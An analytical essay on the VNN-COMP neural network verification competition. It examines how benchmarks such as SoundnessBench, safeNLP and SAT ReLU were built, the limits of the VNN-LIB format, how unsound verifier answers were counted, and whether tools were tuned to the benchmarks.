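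For example, widening a query's date range can't reduce the number of records it returns, so it shouldn't reduce the estimate either. An estimate that breaks this rule could lead the database to choose a poor plan for no reason its users could see.

The property involves two runs of the same network, on x and on x′, but VNN-LIB 1.0 can only refer to one run. The network file therefore has to contain two copies of the network, with both inputs side by side. This preserves the meaning of the property but makes it harder to prove.

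A single neuron shows why merged files are harder to verify. Let N(x) = ReLU(x), with x from −1 to 1 and x′ up to 0.1 larger than x. N(x′) is never smaller than N(x), because a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. But if a verifier treats the two copies as unrelated neurons, its line bounds only show that N(x′) − N(x) is at least −0.5, so it has to split to prove the property. Here one split is enough, but in a full network every undecided neuron appears twice. Roy and colleagues criticise merged files because they prevent verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies.

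### The remaining life of an aircraft part

The Collins RUL CNN benchmark needed no rebuilding. Its three convolutional networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, based on sensor readings from successive moments in flight. Airlines could use these estimates to replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals. An estimate that is too high could keep a worn part in service.

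Collins Aerospace proposed three kinds of property:

- Robustness: if between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must not change too much.
- Monotonicity: if readings shift by 5% to 20% in a given direction, the estimate must move the right way.
- If-then: if the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

The first two apply around single points that a script picks at random from test data. The output at the chosen point is therefore a known number, and the file can compare every other output with it. This let Collins Aerospace state monotonicity in VNN-LIB 1.0 without a second copy of the network. The resulting property is weaker than the one in NN4Sys because it compares each shifted input only with the starting point, not with other shifted inputs, so the estimate could still rise and fall in between.

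Kaulen and colleagues list 400 to 800 varying inputs, but the description of the robustness properties has 2 to 16. The larger figures are probably the total number of readings that the networks take, most of which stay fixed in many instances.

In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, so the networks violate more than a quarter of the properties. A counterexample may not describe a real flight, though, because the property lets each reading vary independently within its range, whereas a real sensor's successive readings are closely related.

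### Random lattices

TLL Verify Bench has no application behind its properties, but James Ferlez still had to rebuild its networks. A two-level lattice (TLL) network combines simple linear functions by taking minimums and then a maximum:

N(x) = max over j of ( min over i in Sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x) ).

Here each ℓᵢ is a linear function, and each set Sⱼ selects some of them. ReLU layers can compute minimums and maximums exactly, so the whole formula becomes a ReLU network. The sizes range from 8 functions and 8 sets to 64 of each.

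The natural layout has a separate path for each set Sⱼ. Many verifiers could read only fully connected networks, so Ferlez stacked the paths into one such network and filled the missing connections with zeros. This is why a network with two inputs and one output can have 67 million parameters. The stacked network computes the same function, but its layout no longer shows the structure that makes these networks easy for a specialised algorithm.

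In every instance, both inputs range from −2 to 2, and the property requires the output to be above or below a random number, with the direction also chosen at random. The number is about as likely to fall inside the network's output range as outside it. A number inside the range always gives a counterexample, while a number outside it gives one for only one of the two directions. About three-quarters of the instances should therefore have a counterexample, which agrees with Ferlez's remark that the scheme favours such instances.

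### Sentences as boxes

The safeNLP benchmark uses classifiers that must recognise sensitive questions put to a chatbot, so that the system can respond properly. One of its two datasets contains questions that ask whether the user is talking to a machine, which European Union law requires a chatbot to answer honestly. The other contains medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could do harm.

Verifiers work with numbers that vary continuously, while sentences consist of words. The proposers bridged this gap in several steps:

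1. They took a sentence from the sensitive class and produced variants of it with the same meaning. Some had changed characters or words, and a language model rephrased others.
2. They turned every variant into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a language model called Sentence-BERT.
3. They found the smallest box that contains all these embeddings, with a lower and an upper limit for each of 30 numbers.
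4. They asked the verifier to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the sensitive class.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, two outputs and 4,226 parameters. The proposers trained it against attacks within these boxes.

A proof guarantees that the classifier recognises all the variants used to make the box, and it also covers the space between them. But the box is a poor match for the set of sentences with the same meaning. A new paraphrase can have an embedding outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Most points inside the box probably don't correspond to any sentence, so the verifier may reject a sound classifier because of a point that no user could produce. Some points might correspond to a harmless sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings, which is far larger than the classifier.

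*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the objects people care about and the numbers a network receives. A full argument needs three steps. The verifier proves a property of the network, then someone shows that this implies a property of the network together with its embedding, and that this in turn implies the desired behaviour of the whole program. VNN-COMP tests only the first step. The gap also appears in simpler cases. If a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier usually checks every number from 0 to 1, including values like 0.97 that have no meaning.

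One of the safeNLP proposers, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, co-wrote that paper, so at least one person behind the benchmark knew what its boxes leave out.

### A malware benchmark without a description

The 2025 and 2026 reports do not describe MalBeWare, so it is harder to assess. The 2026 instance table lists three networks and 50 property files, which make 150 instances. The networks have convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, and about 4,000 inputs can vary.

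Malware classifiers often treat the bytes of a program as the pixels of a greyscale picture, and 4,000 inputs would roughly fit a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. If the property is ordinary robustness on such a picture, it is an odd model of an attacker, because changing every byte a little would usually stop the program from running. A real attacker would more likely change a few bytes completely or add new ones. The proposers haven't given the organisers the description needed to tell whether this criticism applies.

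### What the format kept out

The 2025 paper on programming languages lists four faults in VNN-LIB 1.0:

- It can't express many properties, including those that involve several networks, several runs of one network, or neurons in the hidden layers.
- Its files are long. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes.
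- It lacks a formal definition, so users can't check whether a file really means what they intended.
- It can't refer to a dataset, so a property about every image in a collection needs a separate statement for each one.

Several of the critics were insiders. Edoardo Manino, Taylor Johnson and Haoze Wu co-wrote both this paper and the competition's 2025 report, and Augustin Lemesle develops the verifier PyRAT. Another co-author, Matthew Daggitt, later helped write the new version of the language.

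The LinearizeNN and ml4acopf proposers support the first criticism, since both say they rebuilt a network because of the format. A better language would have helped them, but it would not have helped in three other cases. Ferlez stacked his lattices because many tools couldn't read separate paths. The NN4Sys proposers avoided a tree because verifiers couldn't handle the switch between networks. The α,β-CROWN team replaced sines and cosines with ReLUs, although the earlier benchmark already had the sines and cosines inside the network, where the format was no obstacle.

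Rebuilding the problems also had advantages. Ladner and colleagues say VNN-LIB 1.0 was easy for every tool to read because it was simple. Once the cersyve proposers had merged their controllers, dynamics and certificates, a team could run its existing verifier on them without learning anything about control. With a richer language, every tool team has to do that work instead of one proposer.

Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one engineers deploy. For NN4Sys, a verifier checks two joined copies of a network, while the real system runs only one copy at a time. Building in a drone's dynamics is less of a concern in this respect, because the real system never had a network for the drone's movement.

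### VNN-LIB 2.0

A VNN-LIB 2.0 file starts by declaring one or more networks, with the names and number types of each network's inputs and outputs. It can also name the outputs of hidden layers. The conditions come after the declarations, as in the older version.

A declaration can state that a network is equal to one declared earlier in the file. For monotonicity, the file would declare a network N with input x and an equal network with input x′. The query would be whether N's output at x can be larger than the second network's output at x′ when x ≤ x′. The verifier can then treat the two as runs of one network and share work between them. A second keyword marks two networks as isomorphic, which presumably means that they have the same layout but different weights, like an original network and a retrained one.

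The new version would make some of the rebuilding unnecessary. The LinearizeNN condition is a linear inequality between inputs and outputs, so it can go directly in the file, without the skip connection. The cersyve proposers could declare the certificate twice and require the second copy's input to equal the next state, but they would still need a network or a formula for the dynamics.

The power-grid benchmark would gain less. Roy and colleagues' grammar includes addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, but not sines or cosines. It can express products of voltages, but the equations that depend on angles would have to stay inside the network.

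The 2026 competition was the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0. Every benchmark in the regular track came with files in both the old and new formats, and tools used the old files when they couldn't read something in the new ones. Ladner and colleagues took the wide adoption as a sign that the community wants to verify more complex properties, and the organisers aim to use only the new format in 2027.

Having a file in the new format doesn't mean that a benchmark uses its new features. The proposers' description of LinearizeNN in 2026 still includes the skip connection, for example. Only four benchmarks came solely in the new format, and they are the best evidence of properties that the old one had kept out:

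| Benchmark | Networks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 31 | 50 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | 50 |
| Smart Turn | 1 | 50 |

Ladner and colleagues list these four benchmarks without describing their properties, so their content has to be guessed from the names. The isomorphic set probably compares two collision-avoidance networks with the same layout. It is listed with 50 networks, but ACAS Xu has only 45, so either some are altered versions or the count includes pairs. The monotonic set probably runs one network on two situations and compares the advice it gives. The full name of the cruise-control benchmark includes "non-linear", which suggests a condition that multiplies variables, such as a safe following distance that grows with the square of the speed. Smart Turn is labelled "multimodal", so its network may take more than one kind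 of input.

All four went into the extended track and made up 200 of the contest's 3,618 instances, about 6%. Only six of the 13 tools earned points in that track. The PyRAT team reports that it extended its tool to handle properties with several networks, and that this was easier because its method already tracked relations between different values. SobolBox still reads only the old format.

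## Were the benchmarks hard enough, and could they expose a wrong answer?

The organisers advise proposers to choose tasks that some tools can solve and others cannot, because only those tasks distinguish between the tools. Benchmarks become too easy for this purpose as the tools improve. The organisers kept Cifar2020 as an unscored benchmark for comparison with earlier years until only a few of its instances remained unsolved.

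By 2025, multiple tools could settle every instance of several scored benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that six of the seven tools did so on Collins RUL CNN, and six did on LinearizeNN. Three tools settled all of ACAS Xu, as on Dist Shift. These benchmarks can still separate weak tools from strong ones, but they can't rank the strong ones. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, came second with 3,108.

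### Filtering out the easy images

Proposers can keep a benchmark difficult by discarding easy instances before the contest, and the α,β-CROWN team did this for its image classifiers. For the vision transformers, it dropped two kinds of CIFAR-10 test image:

- images for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample
- images that a plain CROWN-like method could already prove robust

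It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each of the two networks. For CIFAR100 it dropped the images that plain CROWN could prove, but kept some with counterexamples, about 18% of the benchmark, to help identify unsound tools. It used a similar procedure for TinyImageNet.

Filtering makes sense because the six-hour cap counts time limits, not the time tools use. An image with a 100-second limit takes up 100 seconds of the cap even if every tool proves it in one second.

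It does change what the results mean, though. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 transformer instances in 2025, but that doesn't mean it could prove 62.5% of all CIFAR-10 images on these networks.

"Hard" in these benchmarks means hard for plain CROWN. The filter removes any image that CROWN can prove, even if every other method fails on it, and keeps images that CROWN can't prove, even if another method proves them easily. The CROWN family loses some easy points this way, so the filter isn't an obvious advantage for the team that applied it. But the benchmark can't reveal a rival's weakness on images that CROWN proves at once. The team also used CROWN bounds to train the CIFAR100 networks, so that benchmark concentrates on images that the training failed to make easy for CROWN.

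### What happens when nobody can find a counterexample

Filtering out violations has a more serious drawback because of how the competition judges answers. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If it does, the organisers penalise the tools that reported a proof. If no tool supplies one, every reported proof counts as correct. An unsound verifier can therefore do very well on a benchmark whose proposers have removed every instance that an attack can break.

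In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every vision transformer instance, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *SoundnessBench*). The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The proposers of the transformer benchmark now warn that it may not reveal soundness problems.

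The CIFAR100 benchmark shows the value of including some instances that violate the property being checked. In 2025 the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the benchmark's 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples for 29. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. If the benchmark had excluded every image with a counterexample, NNV's total would have looked like a breakthrough.

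The NNV team says one of its methods uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees. That method probably produced many of these "proofs", but the published results don't show which method NNV used for each instance.

### Making an old problem harder without changing its answer

Li and Nguyen write in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* that many existing benchmarks have become trivial, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. Earlier attempts to create benchmarks between these extremes mostly retrained networks or distilled them into new ones. Their tool, ReluSplitter, instead rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove.

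It does this by turning stable neurons, whose ReLU is always on or always off for the allowed inputs, into undecided ones. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is always on, so the neuron outputs z and the verifier has nothing to split. But the same value can come from two neurons:

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

At z = 1 this gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and at z = 3 it gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. Both new neurons are undecided, because z may lie on either side of 2. If the verifier bounds each neuron separately with straight lines, it can show at best that the result exceeds z by at most 0.5. It has to split at z = 2 to recover the exact value. With many such pairs in a network, the verifier has many more cases to consider, although the output is the same as the original network's for every input.

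Li and Nguyen's competition benchmark includes original problems from ACAS Xu and three retired benchmarks (MNIST FC, Oval21 and Cifar Bias Field), along with rewritten versions of those problems. The proposers shortened the time limits for the originals based on earlier results and gave the rewritten versions three times as long. In 2026 the benchmark had 104 networks, 20 property files and 120 instances, which would fit 20 original problems on four networks, with five rewritten versions of each problem.

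Pairs of original and rewritten problems could also help reveal errors. Apart from rounding, both problems in a pair have the same answer, so a tool that proves one and refutes the other must be wrong about one of them. The competition doesn't score this consistency. The difficulty added by rewriting is artificial, since no engineer would deploy a network with such redundant neurons, and a tool that learned to recognise these neurons could merge them again. ReluSplitter moved to the regular track in 2026.

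### Logic puzzles with known answers

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark avoids the problem of unknown answers by turning each of 100 random logical formulas, 50 that can be satisfied and 50 that can't, into a small ReLU network. The formulas are in 3-SAT form, which is a list of clauses that each have three conditions and require at least one to hold. They have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

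The network has one input per variable, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and one hidden layer with one neuron per clause and two per variable. The construction below matches these sizes, though Manino's may differ in its details.

For example, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are false and c is true. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of true and false. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails.

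The verifier could otherwise choose values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The other two neurons prevent this by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these values. The property file specifies y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and an input meeting both conditions exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

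In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only nine of the unsatisfiable instances. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling, without computing guaranteed bounds, gave 33 wrong answers and only 10 correct ones. Those 33 wrong answers were the most that any tool gave on one benchmark under the stricter of the organisers' two checks that year.

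The benchmark tests only part of a verifier. Its networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and no convolutions, attention or pooling, so it would not expose a bug in the code for those three operations.

### Hiding a counterexample from the attack

SoundnessBench fills some of this gap. Its developers wanted networks that break a robustness property at a known point but look robust to the attacks that verifiers try first. Zhou and colleagues built them in four steps:

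1. They drew random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values each, and gave each one of two labels at random. They made sure that the boxes around the inputs did not overlap.
2. For half of the inputs they chose a counterexample close to a corner of the box, with every value shifted by at least 98% of ε.
3. They trained the network to misclassify the chosen points by a narrow margin and to classify correctly every point that a PGD attack found in the boxes.
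4. They attacked the finished network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. They kept a planted counterexample only if all the attacks missed it.

The two training goals conflict because correcting the network around one attacked point can undo an earlier correction elsewhere. The team therefore trained on the attack points from the last 300 rounds together. In a test on four network settings, no planted counterexamples stayed hidden when the team used only the latest round. With 300 rounds, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10 stayed hidden.

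The final set has 26 networks with nine architectures. It includes 206 deliberately hidden counterexamples and 260 ordinary instances with none planted. On two networks, the team measured the distance from the hidden counterexamples to the nearest correctly classified input. It averaged only 0.00026 and 0.00073, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2, so an attack has to land in a tiny part of the input box to succeed.

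The team then ran four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Any claimed proof of an instance with a hidden counterexample had to be wrong. The table shows numbers of instances, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Verifier | Networks affected | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 7 |
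| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh, vision transformer | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none | 0 |
| PyRAT | none | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a software library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and the library assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width. When the windows overlapped, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi.

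The shared bug is a problem because the contest relies on tools checking one another. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT placed first and second in 2025, and their agreement on these networks would have looked like confirmation even though both were wrong. Huan Zhang, one of the benchmark's developers, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, so the benchmark exposed an error in a tool from one of its own developers.

A tool that runs out of time can't give a false proof, so passing SoundnessBench is weaker evidence than failing it. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no errors on the transformers, but they also proved none of the ordinary transformer instances. Zhou and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by adding deliberate bugs to both tools on four networks. They had to shrink the input box and the intermediate bounds by 26% to 50% before a tool gave a false proof. The planted counterexamples lie so close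 to the edge of the input box that shrinking it by 3% would exclude them. The tools probably gave no false proofs at 3% because the remaining problem was still too hard to finish. A verifier with a modest error in its bounds could therefore pass.

### The competition version of SoundnessBench

The version in the 2025 contest was probably less effective than the original. It had a single network with 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 varying inputs, whereas Zhou and colleagues had kept their networks small so that more tools could reach an answer. The public description also stated that every instance was SAT. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary instances so that developers couldn't assume this. In 2025 a developer could read the description and make sure that their tool never reported a proof on this benchmark.

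The 2026 description no longer includes the statement about SAT and mentions planted counterexamples in only some of the properties. The team also added a small residual network, and the benchmark had 60 instances.

The scoring rules add another weakness, because the printed rules penalize a false proof only if a tool produces a counterexample, even though the proposers know the answers. If no tool finds the hidden counterexample, the false proof earns 10 points. Kaulen and colleagues planned to explore using known answers as the ground truth, and Ladner and colleagues repeat this plan for 2026.

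### How many wrong answers did the 2025 contest find?

The organisers published two counts for the regular track in 2025 because they found that, due to rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For one count, a counterexample had to violate the property with no error allowed when the organisers ran the network. The other allowed an error of 0.000001. Both counts include reported violations without a valid counterexample.

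| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance added 433 wrong answers, all of them reported proofs. Each tool lost one accepted proof for every wrong answer it gained, and its number of accepted counterexamples stayed the same.

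The exact check therefore gave credit to contradictory answers. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. SobolBox reported 795 accepted proofs on the same benchmark. If α,β-CROWN's answers were correct, at least 362 of those proofs were wrong, but the organisers penalised SobolBox for only 21 answers. SobolBox's developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so errors were to be expected.

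NNV's result on CIFAR100 also depended on the check. Under the exact check, its 190 proofs earned the full 100 points and α,β-CROWN received 67.9. Under the tolerant check, NNV had 19 wrong answers, equal to the minimum overlap on that benchmark. Its total score fell from 796.4 to 697.3, and it dropped from fifth to sixth, behind nnenum.

Of the 62 wrong answers in the exact count, 33 came from SAT ReLU, 22 from safeNLP, four from CIFAR100, and one each from ACAS Xu and cersyve. The remaining one, from NeuralSAT, must have occurred on SoundnessBench, TinyImageNet or TLL Verify Bench. SoundnessBench therefore exposed at most one wrong answer under the exact check, while ordinary benchmarks with some violations left in exposed at least 28. This may mean that the tools had become sounder on networks like those in SoundnessBench, that they ran out of time, or that nobody found the counterexamples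 needed to refute a false proof.

A single wrong answer can cancel a tool's score on a small benchmark. CORA answered 11 of cersyve's 12 instances correctly, for 110 points, and one incorrectly, for a penalty of 150. The organisers counted the resulting −40 as zero.

### A stricter check in 2026

For 2026 the organisers changed how they validate counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the property's conditions without any tolerance. If the network's output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but only an exact counterexample can be used to penalise another tool's proof.

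This tolerance protects a sound tool when a rival's counterexample to a property it proved exists only because of rounding. It also protects an unsound tool when the only known counterexample is borderline, so contradictory answers can both earn points. The 2026 counts of wrong answers are therefore not directly comparable with the tolerant count for 2025.

Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers in the regular track in 2026. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes mostly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Ladner and colleagues count invalid counterexamples and false proofs together, although an invalid counterexample is much easier to detect.

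### How far does a simple method get?

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the competition's organisers, entered the verifier SuperSimple in 2026 to find out which benchmarks had become too easy. SuperSimple first runs a PGD attack to look for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes bounds with plain CROWN, and then with the version that adjusts the slopes of the lines used to bound the activation functions. It never splits a problem into cases, so the problem stays unsolved if these bounds are inconclusive.

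SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, or 46%, on a machine without a graphics processor. It finished ninth of the 13 tools and settled more instances than nnenum, an established verifier that does split.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. This supports Troxell and colleagues' preference for true but hard-to-prove properties, because a basic attack does nearly as well as the best tool on many of the competition's false properties.

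The 46% overstates how easy the contest was, because safeNLP alone supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. On the official score, which counts every benchmark equally, SuperSimple got 665.3 of a possible 2,400 points, or 28%. That figure understates how easy the contest was, since the penalties for SuperSimple's 14 wrong answers may have wiped out its points on some benchmarks. Neither figure supports calling the contest trivial, but a large share of the instances didn't require the branch-and-bound methods that the contest is supposed to compare.

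### Choosing problems by running time

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which was in the regular track in 2026. Certified training produces networks whose robustness should be easy to prove. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties.

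| Images and ε | Network | Correct without disturbance | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

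Because of the timeouts, the first two rows don't show which network is more robust. The standard network has 66.04% of images proved robust, against 60.28% for the wide one. If every timed-out property were true, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wide network would be ahead.

Kaulen grouped the properties by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them in the trial. For each network he sampled two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. This gave 60 instances, 18 of which had timed out. They share the six-hour budget, so each has about 360 seconds if the limits are equal. Even some instances that α,β-CROWN solved in the trial may therefore time out in the contest without faster hardware or better settings.

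Sampling by running time keeps some easy instances for weaker tools and adds hard ones for the strongest, which follows the organisers' advice more closely than discarding whatever CROWN can prove. But it makes the measure of difficulty depend even more on one verifier. A property that α,β-CROWN proves in two seconds counts as easy although another method may need an hour, and a property that times out may be simple for a method that nobody tried.

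The 18 timed-out instances also have no known answers. If one tool reports a proof for such an instance and no other tool can settle it, the organisers cannot check the proof. Tools could solve this by producing proofs that a separate program can check, as is already possible for counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal, but the 2026 contest did not require it.

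## Were the tools tuned to the benchmarks?

Yes, and the rules allowed it, but "tuning" can mean three things, with different consequences for the results. A team can choose settings for each benchmark, such as whether to split inputs or neurons. It can spend its development time on whatever the announced benchmarks require. Or it can fit its tool to the particular images and properties of the final run, in which case a good result is little evidence of how the tool would do on other problems. The organisers have permitted benchmark-specific settings and encouraged some of the development work, but have tried to prevent teams from fitting their tools to those particular images and properties.

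### Settings for each benchmark

Brix and colleagues write in their review of the first three years that in 2021 teams could tune their tools for each benchmark on an initial set of instances. This was still allowed in 2022, and in practice teams could also tune for each network. Each team submits a script that receives the network file, the property file and the time limit, so the script can inspect the network before choosing its settings.

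According to the review, many of the most successful tools combine several strategies, each with its own parameters, and their performance can vary a lot with choices such as whether to split inputs or neurons.

Another setting is the batch size, the number of subproblems that a verifier bounds at once on a graphics processor. A batch large enough to keep the processor busy on ACAS Xu would not fit in its memory on VGGNet16. VGGNet16 has 13.6 million neurons, and storing a lower and an upper limit for each as 32-bit numbers takes about 109 megabytes per subproblem. Ten of the 13 teams in 2026 chose a machine whose graphics processor has 24 gigabytes of memory, which would hold at most about 220 of these subproblems even if the verifier stored nothing else. By the same calculation, it would hold 10 million subproblems for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons.

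Time limits also matter, because a ten-second attack to find counterexamples uses half the time allowed for a safeNLP instance but less than 1% of the 20 minutes allowed for a VGGNet16 instance.

Some of these choices affect soundness as well as speed. The α,β-CROWN team lists both 32-bit and 64-bit numbers for its tool. The 64-bit format takes twice the memory but reduces rounding errors. Brix and colleagues thought few or none of the submitted tools were fully protected against such errors, and that the problem was worst for tools using the 32-bit format for speed.

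The teams' descriptions in the reports by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues show how openly they treat such choices.

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Settings that depend on the benchmark, according to its developers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | the commercial solver Gurobi for "certain benchmarks"; an exact method for smaller networks |
| PyRAT | 3 | in 2025, different verification modes and ways of representing ranges |
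| NeuralSAT | 4 | none |
| NNV | 5 | a solver approach tailored to "the benchmark at hand" |
| SobolBox | 12 | a separate search mode for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs |
| Agate | 13 | only smaller batches for large networks |

SuperSimple, the deliberately simple baseline, follows the same steps on every benchmark. The descriptions of the other six tools include nothing about benchmark-specific settings, so their developers may or may not have used them.

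NNV's developers give the most detail. Their tool first samples inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a coarse estimate of the possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally an exact one where possible. The size of the network and its input determine which step the tool starts with. For larger networks, NNV also has a probabilistic method, conformal prediction, so whether its UNSAT answer is a proof can depend on the method chosen for the benchmark.

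How well a setting works on other problems depends on how the tool chooses it. A rule such as "split the inputs if no more than 30 of them vary" works on a network that the developers have never seen. A table entry such as "for ACAS Xu, split the inputs" gives the same result in the contest but is useless elsewhere. The descriptions of NNV and PyRAT mention choosing settings by network size, which a general rule could use, but also by benchmark.

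The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate copy of its tool for each competition. It describes this copy as "only for reproducing competition results" and directs everyone else to the main version. It is unclear from the description whether the copy contains settings that make little sense outside the competition or just preserves the code as submitted.

### Building a tool for the announced problems

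Brix and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some tools were "heavily optimized for the specific benchmarks of that year's competition". They argued that running those tools on another year's benchmarks would therefore not measure progress. They named no tools and gave no figures, but all five had worked on tools that competed between 2020 and 2022.

A team has at most about three months to work with a new benchmark before it must submit its tool, but it has far longer with most benchmarks because they are reused from earlier years. All 25 benchmarks from 2025 returned in 2026, some in revised versions, and they made up 23 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track.

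Teams can also practise at little cost. From 2022 they could run their tools on the competition's rented machines as often as they needed, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for the machines that first year. In 2026 the organisers released their evaluation software so that teams could run the same tests on their own servers, though they acknowledged that this assumes every team has one.

The organisers accept some of this preparation. Brix and colleagues advise new teams to test their tools on past benchmarks, and suggest starting with fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which cover many benchmarks for relatively little work.

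Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, supports only those two types of network, and its developers describe it as unfinished. In 2026 it entered 11 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks and scored 1,000.5 points, an average of 91 out of 100 on each. Perfect settings on those 11 could have added at most 99.5 points, about the maximum score for one more benchmark. A tool in the middle of the ranking gains far more from supporting another type of network than from adjusting parameters.

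Other teams extended their tools in ways that match the benchmarks. For 2026, the nnenum team reduced the memory its tool needs for convolutions and added some support for residual connections. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team introduced Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a subproblem that the verifier has already ruled out and tightens the bounds on what remains. The team reports that it cut both problem size and total running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions, the subject of its own LSNC-ReLU benchmark. The technique works for both input and neuron splitting, so work inspired by one benchmark can improve a tool in general.

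SobolBox is a less reassuring case. Its 2026 description includes a special mode for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs. That fits SAT ReLU, where the tool gave many wrong answers in 2025. In this mode it looks for counterexamples and never claims that a property holds. On other benchmarks it still reports that properties hold (UNSAT) on the basis of sampling, and its developer still calls those answers unsound. SobolBox had only two wrong answers in the regular track in 2026, although the organisers had also changed how they checked counterexamples. If the special mode was a response to the 2025 results, the developer fixed the problem only for the kind of benchmark that exposed it.

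### Benchmarks that grew out of a tool

A tool can also fit a benchmark because the tool's developers proposed it. The α,β-CROWN team based its vision transformer benchmark on its own research into verifying networks with general nonlinear operations. The CORA team took its networks from the experiments for its own training method. Ferlez took the lattice networks in TLL Verify Bench from those he had used to test FastBATLLNN, a verifier specialised in such networks. In each case, the proposer's tool had already been run on very similar problems before the benchmark entered the competition.

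Brix and colleagues ask developers of specialised tools to submit a benchmark that highlights the specialisation. This makes sense, since a general contest would otherwise have no place for a tool that does one thing very well. It also gives other teams a reason to work on a problem they might have ignored.

Teams seem to gain only a limited advantage on the benchmarks they propose. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled more of Bak's VGGNet16 benchmark than his tool nnenum did, and three tools from other teams settled all of the Marabou team's Dist Shift. But proposing a benchmark can help a team even if it doesn't win, because choosing a problem its tool can solve at least ensures that it won't score zero there.

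### Drawing new instances

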